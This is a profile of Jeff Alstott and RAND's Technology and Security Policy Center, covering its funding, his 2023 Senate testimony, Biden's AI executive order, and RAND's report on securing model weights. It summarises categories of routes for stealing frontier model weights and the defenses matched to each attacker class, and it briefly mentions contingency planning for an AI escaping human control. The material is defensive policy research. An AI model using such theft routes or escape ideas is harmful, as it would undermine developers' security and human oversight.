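# Jeff Alstott and RAND's research on frontier AI and national security

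## Alstott's career, the RAND center and its funders

Jeff Alstott is an information scientist and former White House official who was the founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) at RAND, an American research organization. TASP studied what advanced artificial intelligence means for national security: how a rival state might steal it, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, how much electricity and how many chips it needs, and what governments could do in response. The center's staff took their findings to the White House, federal agencies, and the UK and EU governments. In October 2025, RAND merged TASP into a larger center, which continues its work under another director.

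RAND is a nonprofit that works mostly for governments. Its revenue in fiscal year 2025 was $469.7 million, net of subcontracts and of research that RAND starts itself. About 71 percent of that came from US federal agencies, based on figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are research bodies that the US government pays for and outside organizations operate. Contributions and foundation grants came to $91.4 million in 2025, a little under a fifth of the total. RAND uses philanthropic money partly for projects too new or too urgent to attract an ordinary client. The security of advanced AI was such a subject in 2023, and TASP grew with private funding.

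A few terms come up constantly in the center's work. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, which is why a thief would want them. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

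### From intelligence research to RAND

Before working in AI policy, Alstott earned a doctorate from Cambridge on complex networks, the study of how the connections within a system affect what it does. He has also published on animal behavior, computational neuroscience, statistical methods, and science and technology forecasting. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, a short biography from his time in government, also lists work for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago.

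The part of Alstott's career that best explains TASP began with his job as a program manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds long-range research for the US intelligence community. Program managers there pick a problem, pay outside teams to work on it and judge the results. His portfolio covered artificial intelligence, biosecurity, analytic methods and technology forecasting, which overlaps heavily with what TASP later studied. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for Singapore's international conference on AI, he also helped lead working groups on how intelligence agencies collect and analyze information about AI, and belonged to a team that won an award for technology counterintelligence. Counterintelligence means keeping secrets from foreign spies, and protecting model weights is a version of the same problem.

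Alstott then held two White House posts. At the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, he was assistant director for technology competition and risks. He was also director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy. Both titles combined competition with other countries and the dangers of technology, as TASP later did.

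Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in July 2022, had worked at the same institutions. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) lists him as a former director of IARPA and as the official who led White House policy on technology and national security, at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Between IARPA and the White House, he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The shared background matters because Matheny decided where much of the donors' money went.

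Alstott also worked for the federal government after moving to RAND. He was an expert at the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, and ran a program there on forecasting technology and getting better returns from research spending. In August 2024 he discussed one such initiative, Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes, in The AI Policy Podcast's *The Past, Present, and Future of Technology Forecasting with Jeff Alstott* (2024). The Singapore biography still listed both roles in April 2025. So for at least eight months, and probably longer, Alstott held a position at a federal agency while directing a center with substantial donor backing.

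### What TASP was

TASP, also known as the Center for Technology and Security Policy, was probably founded in 2023, though RAND's descriptions of it give no date and the month is unknown. RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a job advertisement from 2026, puts the start of TASP and a sister center less than three years earlier, so in 2023 at the earliest. By April 2024, TASP had a director and was advertising for an associate director. RAND received the first large gift for its technology policy work in April 2023.

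TASP and its sister center, the Meselson Center, were both part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and RAND describes them as the division's inaugural centers. The Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. TASP focused on "high-consequence, dual-use technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses. AI was its first priority, and it also covered biotechnology.

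The way the center divided its work affects how much of its output should be credited to Alstott personally. RAND's *Associate Director, Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP)*, an advertisement from spring 2024, describes an associate director who would shape the research agenda with the director, start new projects, and find a principal investigator (the researcher responsible for a study) to lead each one. The associate director would also review all of the center's analysis and work with a quality assurance manager from the wider division. A second RAND advertisement a few weeks later, *Operations and Senior Project Manager TASP Center*, also mentions a director of analysis and a fellowship coordinator, and gives the new operations manager a role in budgeting and hiring. The advertisements don't name the people who held these posts, and people's actual work can differ from their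 job descriptions, but the center was designed to have several people between the director and a finished report. A TASP study is therefore evidence of what Alstott chose to build and support, while his testimony, his interviews and the papers with his name on them are much better evidence of what he himself thinks.

By the summer of 2025 the research had settled into at least three lines:

- **Technology policy and governance.** This team wrote policy options for American and European officials, some of them at very short notice. Its work included a response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan.
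- **The geopolitics of AGI.** A second team asked what general AI would do to relations between states and what an American strategy for it should look like.
- **Technical analysis of AI infrastructure.** Here researchers built quantitative models and forecasts about chips, export controls (government limits on what companies may sell abroad) and electricity, and tracked new data centers and China's semiconductor supply chain.

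RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, a job advertisement from July 2025, mentions the policy and geopolitics teams, and its *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, from June, mentions the technical line of work. The remit had become wide by July, when possible subjects for a new resident ranged from American administrative law to contingency plans for an AI system that escapes human control.

Both advertisements offered one-year appointments, renewable up to three years, with salaries from $115,400 to $246,600. RAND said the short term was meant to create urgency. It also led to turnover, and RAND advertised that former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, the British and American AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This recruiting copy gives no names or numbers, so it cannot show how many took such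 jobs. But it suggests that TASP had influence partly through its former staff, and that RAND saw their departures as a selling point.

By the time of RAND's 2026 advertisement, TASP and the Meselson Center together had grown to about 75 full-time staff, ten of them in operations and administration. RAND gave no separate figure for TASP.

### The gifts

Most of the documented funding for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Between April 2023 and May 2025, it made six gifts to RAND, totaling $32 million, from its program on potential risks from advanced AI.

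These were discretionary gifts, meaning RAND's president decides how to spend the money. Under an ordinary research contract, the client pays for a study it has specified. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, an entry in the foundation's grants database, records one such gift from October 2023 and lists how Matheny used it. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, keeps parallel records, including entries for August 2024 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*) and May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*).

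| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Launching a technology policy training program and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several initiatives, including the training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund | Open Philanthropy |
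| July 2024 | $5 million | Multiple initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP, in full | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several initiatives, including the same four as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

The six gifts, which total $32 million, gave TASP at least $6 million and at most the full amount, and the public records do not narrow the range further. People sometimes mistake the total for TASP's budget, but only the August 2024 gift went entirely to the center by name. The gifts also supported a graduate school and a China center, which are separate from TASP even if they shared staff with it. At least four of the other five gifts contributed to a research fund on emerging technology and security, and some of that money could well have paid for TASP studies.

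Six million dollars would pay roughly 24 to 52 researchers for one year at the salaries RAND advertised in 2025, not counting benefits, rent or travel. A sizable center would have needed more than that to run for about two years.

Some of the funding came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many groups that work on the dangers of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes his grant rounds, listed $1,022,000 for the general support of TASP in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In these rounds, evaluators estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, an algorithm turns their estimates into recommended amounts, and Tallinn makes final adjustments. TASP's total included $490,000 awarded before the round ended and $22,000 pledged to match other donors' gifts. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants, so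 TASP may not receive the full sum. RAND does list Tallinn, under directed gifts, among its donors of $100,000 or more for fiscal year 2025.

In the same list, RAND puts Coefficient Giving, which gave through the National Philanthropic Trust, and a donor called Longview under unrestricted gifts. This is consistent with the earlier gifts, which were discretionary. But RAND sorts its funders by type and does not say which of its centers each one supported, so it is unclear from the list whether Longview, for instance, paid for any AI research. RAND also does not list how much each donor gave. The May 2025 gift is the latest one with a date in the two foundations' records.

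Open Philanthropy gave a further $14 million, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, for research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and for training people in the field. The gift came through the foundation's biosecurity program, so it does not count toward the AI total, even though some of RAND's later work covered both subjects.

### Who chose the questions

For much of TASP's work, researchers at the center picked a question they expected government officials to face, used donors' money to answer it, and then took the answer to those officials. In the usual picture of a think tank like RAND, an agency brings the question and pays for the report under contract.

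RAND describes much of the successor center's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors." The word "much" allows for some paid government work, as does a 2024 advertisement for TASP's operations manager, whose duties included handling contracts and proposals. Yet no public record identifies a TASP study that a government agency commissioned. RAND's funder list for 2025 includes the US Department of Commerce, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it does not link any of them to TASP. Those bodies could have hired any of RAND's hundreds of researchers outside the AI field.

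The center's advisory work also differs from commissioned work, because the officials who ask for advice have not necessarily paid for it. TASP's advertisements mention rapid-response analysis for decision-makers and regular technical advice to unnamed "key stakeholders". The response on the AI Action Plan, for example, answered a White House request for comments that was open to the general public.

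There is a good case for this arrangement. Agencies tend to commission research on problems they already have, and in early 2023 few had budgeted for research on the theft of model weights. A center with its own money can start at once, publish an answer that no agency would have wanted to pay for, and drop a subject that events have made irrelevant. Matheny's discretion also protected RAND, because the donor had no contractual say over which studies went ahead or what they found.

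That protection has limits. Open Philanthropy gave through a program devoted to reducing risks from advanced AI. It wrote that it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security", and it returned with new funding five times in about two years. Such a donor can have an effect without dictating findings, because it can decide which subjects have a well-staffed center and can decline to renew its funding. Government clients have the same power over the rest of RAND, but there are many of them and they want different things, while TASP's documented funders were few and shared a concern. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 led to a public dispute over whether this funding had swayed RAND's advice to the government.

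### The successor center

TASP and the Meselson Center merged on October 1, 2025, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND announced in a newsletter that November. The stated aim was to combine policy analysis with technical expertise. In a 2026 advertisement, RAND described the two halves slightly differently from the newsletter, as a center on AI policy (TASP) and a center on AI security and biosecurity (Meselson). Their work was never divided that neatly, since TASP had also advertised for people who could work on information security.

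Sella Nevo directs CAST. He came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that applied machine learning to flood forecasting and other humanitarian work, and he is best known at RAND for research on protecting model weights. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a RAND interview from July 2026, he described the center's role as bringing together people in technology, national security and policy. He also said that CAST had given the US government and frontier AI companies recommendations on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but he did not say who had paid for the work.

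Under its new name, CAST still works on several of TASP's subjects, including energy, computing power and the design of AI policy. It also works on the early detection of new pathogens and on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that existing life might have no defense against. CAST and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, jointly run a project called Canary that evaluates the risks of frontier AI. Another CAST research project aims to build AI analysts that could do the center's own work at machine speed.

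In July 2025 the team on the geopolitics of AGI was part of TASP, but by March 2026 the division had a separate center on that subject alongside CAST, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Because of this change, and because CAST also took in a second center, CAST is not simply TASP under a new name.

It is unclear what Alstott did after the merger, and no public source gives his position in 2026. On October 6, 2025, five days after the merger took effect, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, published a long conversation with him, *RAND's Jeff Alstott on Facts and Policymaking* (2025). The podcast page, ChinaTalk's *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking*, introduced him as TASP's founding director, but a person keeps that title after leaving the job, and the recording may be older than the merger. In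 November 2026 the leadership list in RAND's *Staff* included Nevo as founding director of CAST and Bill Zito as associate director and head of AI policy, but not Alstott. He may have left RAND or stayed as a researcher, since the list covers only the center's leaders.

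## The 2023 Senate testimony and the AI executive order

Alstott gave the fullest public account of his own policy views in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, a few months after RAND received its first large gift for technology policy. In the written version, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said that the opinions were his alone, not RAND's, and that he was building on testimony Matheny had given Congress earlier that year. Six weeks later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained several measures similar to those in Alstott's testimony. A public dispute followed over RAND's part in writing the order.

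### Why oversight had to start before release

Alstott argued that AI was improving much faster than anyone's ability to make it safe. Algorithms, chips, investment and the workforce were all growing exponentially, while the sciences of explaining a model's behavior, testing it for dangerous abilities and designing safeguards were "still in their infancy". He expected that, without good safeguards, broadly capable models would make biological, cyber and nuclear weapons easier to develop and spread.

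His case for acting early depended on how companies release models. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the public use the model over the internet can still change or withdraw it. Once a company publishes the whole model, however, anyone can copy it and "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", so the government has to act before then. Alstott wanted oversight of the hardware, the training run and the release. The hardware is a practical place to start because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and costs millions of dollars, or soon billions.

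This is a good argument for checking models before release, but checking requires a way to tell which models are dangerous, and Alstott said the tools for that were immature. When Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the subcommittee, asked him what research would make AI safer, he suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. He warned that any such technique would fail in the long run if it didn't keep up with the models' growing power.

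The witnesses also disagreed about biological threats. Alstott testified that existing models could already help nonstate actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics, a claim RAND was still testing in its own experiment. Dewey Murdick, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low, and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted DNA orders screened.

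The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows more plainly than Alstott's written testimony how much power he wanted the government to have. He thought existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical software, but that no part of government had clear authority to stop the release of an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. He wanted Congress to create that authority, and suggested it could go to a new independent agency or to the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Officials would check certain models and give each "a green light or a red light". He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration approves a rocket launch only if the rocket points away from people's houses.

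### The six proposals

Alstott recommended six actions:

1. Owners of computing clusters that could train powerful AI, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, would report them to the government and protect them from cyberattack. They would also follow a know-your-customer rule, meaning they would check who was running any very large computation and why.
2. Developers of frontier models would have to guard them against theft and leaks, during training and afterward. He suggested applying this to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier system.
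3. Independent assessors would examine those models before training, at regular intervals during it, and again before release. The government could hold back a model that was not safe enough until the developer fixed it.
4. Companies and public bodies would have a safe harbor, a protected setting in which to share safety and security problems in their AI systems and work on solutions.
5. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, would have to check their customers.
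6. Synthesis companies would screen genetic material above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), for its potential to cause disease.

The numbers were examples, and he left the 10^26 and 50-base-pair figures out of his spoken statement.

### What the executive order took up

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is far broader than the testimony. It also covers jobs, immigration, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The overlap with Alstott's list is almost entirely in section 4.2, on reporting by AI developers and cluster owners, and section 4.4, on biological and other weapons.

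In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter cites the testimony and the order but does not compare them item by item. The table makes that comparison and splits up the proposals that had several parts.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order provides | Result |
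|---|---|---|
| 1. Report large clusters | Owners must report each cluster's location and total computing power, above 10^20 operations per second | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
| 1. Protect clusters from cyberattack | No such duty on cluster owners | Absent |
| 1. Check who uses clusters | The Commerce Department must propose rules on reporting and identifying foreign customers of US cloud companies | Partly adopted |
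| 2. Secure models above 10^26 operations | Developers must report how they protect training runs and weights, but the order sets no minimum standard | Partly adopted |
| 3. Independent assessment | Developers must report the results of red-team tests, but no outside assessor is required | Partly adopted |
| 3. Power to hold back a model | None | Absent |
| 4. Safe harbor | None | Absent |
| 5. Check buyers of synthetic DNA | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partly adopted |
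| 6. Screen DNA above 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with no length threshold | Partly adopted |

Cruz was right that the order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but it did not include all six proposals. Cluster reporting was the only one it adopted roughly as Alstott had described it, and it omitted the safe harbor.

The most important difference is that the order included no power to hold back a model. It based its demands on developers on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but used that law only to collect information. A developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without violating the order. Section 4.4 left the question of stronger powers for later, asking the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training, release and use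 of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

The closest thing to a safe harbor is a planned program to record clinical errors caused by AI, including a central repository of harmful incidents. It would not have covered a frontier developer that found, for example, a dangerous biological capability in a new model.

Under the order, agencies that fund life-sciences research would require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA from companies that follow the screening framework. This gives sellers a strong commercial reason to join, but a malicious buyer with private money could still look for a seller that has not joined. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the third witness at the hearing, pointed out that existing biosecurity rules mostly rely on lists of known pathogens, and that AI might help someone design a pathogen that is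 not on any list. The order told officials to keep identifying dangerous sequences, but this helps against a new pathogen only if they can recognize its sequence as dangerous.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order was stricter than Alstott's testimony, setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one.

### How the thresholds compare

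Alstott counted chips, while the order's threshold for clusters was set in operations per second. An advanced AI chip of that period could perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them could perform about 10^19, a tenth of the threshold. An owner would have needed about 100,000 such chips before having to report.

A cluster of 10,000 chips could still train a very large model. Chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them, so a training run might use 40 percent of their theoretical speed. At that rate the cluster would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster at the order's threshold for computing clusters would complete the same run in 29 days.

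So a developer could have crossed the order's threshold for models in under ten months on a cluster that its owner never had to report. The developer still had to report the model itself, but one reason to track clusters is to catch developers who don't report, and the higher threshold for clusters made the order less useful for that. The order also counted only machines in a single data center, so a company could have stayed below the limit by spreading its chips across several sites. These thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them and keep the new ones up to date.

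### Politico's reporting and the donors

In December 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published an article on RAND's role in the order. According to Cruz's letter, which cites the article, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. The letter refers to one of these staff members as a senior information scientist, which is Alstott's job title. It also cites the article as reporting that Matheny said, days before the signing, that RAND had helped draft the order.

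Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon about the story for a Politico newsletter. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees expressed concern about the organization's AI work. Some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism after taking money from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its supporters prioritize the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Bordelon thought it fairly normal for Matheny and Alstott to go straight from the White House to a think tank that still advised it. He was more troubled by what he described as both men's links with "an ideological movement". In the interview, he offered no evidence about Alstott's own beliefs or any personal tie to the movement.

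As Bordelon understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond a subject area, and he did not accuse donors of dictating conclusions. But he thought that so much money for one subject led think tanks to repeat each other and made skeptics reluctant to publicly criticize the focus on existential risk. He also reported a more cynical explanation for that focus, that talk of catastrophe keeps policymakers away from privacy, bias and copyright, where regulation could hurt AI companies sooner.

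Another objection was that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative website, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions, instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. This standard seems too strict, since think tanks routinely propose policies and Alstott had presented his in public. It would be more serious if officials had used RAND's wording without examining it, but no public evidence shows that they did.

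RAND replied that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations. A spokesperson also described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Cruz dismissed this description as an attempt to play down the work. In another part of RAND's response, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said RAND's purpose is to research important topics and share the results.

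### Cruz's letter

Cruz had been investigating outside influence on AI policy for months before he wrote to RAND. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* (2024) describes his requests to four federal agencies for information about staff brought in to carry out the executive order, including people on loan from outside organizations. In a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024, he gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in drafting the order and to name everyone who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of former federal employees RAND had hired since the signing and a list of its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) lists two further demands,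 for RAND's meetings with federal employees from June through October 2023 and for all documents and research it had given the government since Biden took office. No reply from RAND appears to be public.

Much of the letter is about online speech. Cruz argued that the order would let the government control what AI could tell Americans, and connected this to RAND's earlier contracts to study misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. None of Alstott's six proposals concerns misinformation or the political content of a model's output.

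The letter's claims about conflicts of interest are better supported. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy grantee that places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. These ties deserved scrutiny, though none of them was Alstott's. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. His figure of $16 million for 2023 matches the foundation's two gifts that year, but some of that money went to work unrelated to the order.

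### Access, drafting and donor control

The critics make three claims, some better supported than others. RAND indisputably had access to the White House, where Matheny and Alstott had both worked on the same subjects.

RAND also contributed to the order, since it acknowledged making recommendations. The order's overlap with the testimony, down to the figure of 10^26, is consistent with Politico's report of written drafts. But the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences came from RAND or how much officials changed. The order omits the strongest proposal on Alstott's list, which suggests that RAND did not get everything it wanted. The omission may have a legal explanation. Alstott had told the senators that the authority to stop a model did not clearly exist, and a president cannot create new regulatory powers by executive order.

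Evidence that donors controlled the advice is much weaker. No public document shows a donor asking for any of the six proposals. Alstott had worked on AI and biosecurity in the intelligence community before RAND received the gifts, so his interest in these risks did not begin with Open Philanthropy's money. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which is critical of such networks, likewise concedes that Matheny's ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology did not prove that the center or its donors dictated his opinions.

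More plausibly, donors helped people who already shared their concerns to be heard in Washington. The finished order still addressed the nearer-term problems that Bordelon's sources cared about, with whole sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, and provisions on copyright. The critics could fairly answer that most of those sections give instructions to federal agencies, while section 4.2 put duties directly on AI developers.

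### Revocation and the ideas that returned

The reporting duties rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke, and President Trump did so in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Cruz had proposed rescinding the order while Democrats still ran the Commerce Committee, according to FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*.

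Some of the ideas came back on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is a narrow version of Alstott's third proposal, without the biological testing or the checks during training. The order also says the arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so it still gives the government no power to stop a developer from going ahead.

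A second measure in the 2026 order partly resembles the safe harbor. The government and industry are to set up a clearinghouse to share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse is for flaws in software generally, which AI has become very good at finding, while Alstott wanted developers to share problems in the AI systems themselves. The order has no cluster reporting, no security standard for model weights and nothing on synthetic DNA.

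Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the new order a "rehash" of proposals in the 2023 order and several bills (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That fairly describes its subjects, but the 2023 order required developers to report, while cooperation under the new one is voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* found the final language softer than an earlier draft's and interpreted the delay as a sign of how much influence technology executives had over the White House.

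One of those executives, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that he had called for mandatory testing that would cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cyberattacks. In an essay published that month, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because little else had seemed possible. He thought recent models, above all Claude Mythos Preview, had made the risks undeniable. Anthropic's accompanying plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes independent evaluators, protection for model weights, and government power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that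 plan could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this difference as central.

Anthropic's June plan revived Alstott's second and third proposals, with the same aviation comparison. It focused on stopping deployment, while Alstott had also wanted the government to be able to halt further development. There is no public evidence that Amodei took the idea from Alstott, and comparisons with aviation are common in debates about AI. As of early December 2026, Congress had not created the power Alstott asked for in 2023.

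## The report on securing AI model weights

In 2023, Alstott proposed to the Senate that developers be required to guard frontier models against theft. Such a rule needs some way to tell good protection from bad, and RAND published one in May 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might get hold of a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes the defenses a developer would need against each class.

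Developers pay to train a model before anyone can use it. Stealing the weights is tempting because a thief then pays only to run the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while the authors estimate that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

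Safeguards such as monitoring and account bans work only on the developer's own servers, so they cannot stop misuse of a stolen copy running elsewhere. The developer also cannot recall the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral.

The report focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture (its basic design), and much training data comes from public websites. Weights, by contrast, fill terabytes of storage, and most people who use a model never need to read the file.

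### Alstott's share

Sella Nevo wrote the report with Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and four colleagues at RAND: Alstott, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Ajay Karpur. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter from the month of publication, names Nevo as the lead author. Alstott is listed last on the cover, but he was involved from an early stage, having written a 2023 interim version with Matheny and three others. Who wrote which part is not public.

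RAND (2024) credits the work to the Meselson Center, not to TASP, and says that gifts from its supporters paid for it. RAND thanks eleven people for help with editing, reviewing and strategy, including Matheny and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It does not name the donors or explain what Karnofsky contributed. But it leaves open which models deserve protection, the question on which a donor's views would have mattered most.

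### How the authors built the framework

The main evidence came from interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. The other 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The authors also used academic papers, government guidance and reports of past breaches. They kept an attack route on the list if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

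The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four categories, with 15 routes in total, cover conventional computer intrusion: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual kinds of access to data or networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Physical entry is the largest category, with seven routes.

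Experts then scored each route for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. The authors generally placed a defense at the lowest security level where the matching attacker scored above 1.

Nine routes score 1 for everyone up to organized criminals but higher for states. (The report's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) Six of the nine involve physical entry or people, so a company that has worried only about hackers may have no defense against those six.

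### Five attackers and five levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the defenses of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
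| SL2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
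| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, verified hardware |

A company meets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services. SL2 mostly requires applying industry best practice everywhere. From SL3 upward, the company must assume that attackers will get through some of its defenses, so RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

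At SL4, the company can no longer trust software alone to enforce the most important rules. One hardware measure limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary text per second, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps not for a popular commercial service. The experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would work without hurting legitimate users.

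They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. The authors thought it was feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

SL5 was out of reach. The report defines it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The authors believed that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community.

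RAND (2024) also made eight urgent recommendations, mostly SL3 measures, and thought that a company could carry out most of them within about a year if it prioritized them. Frontier developers had not fully implemented them at the time. The measures needed to defend against the strongest states might take five years, so RAND wanted work on them to start soon.

### Moving from SL2 to SL3

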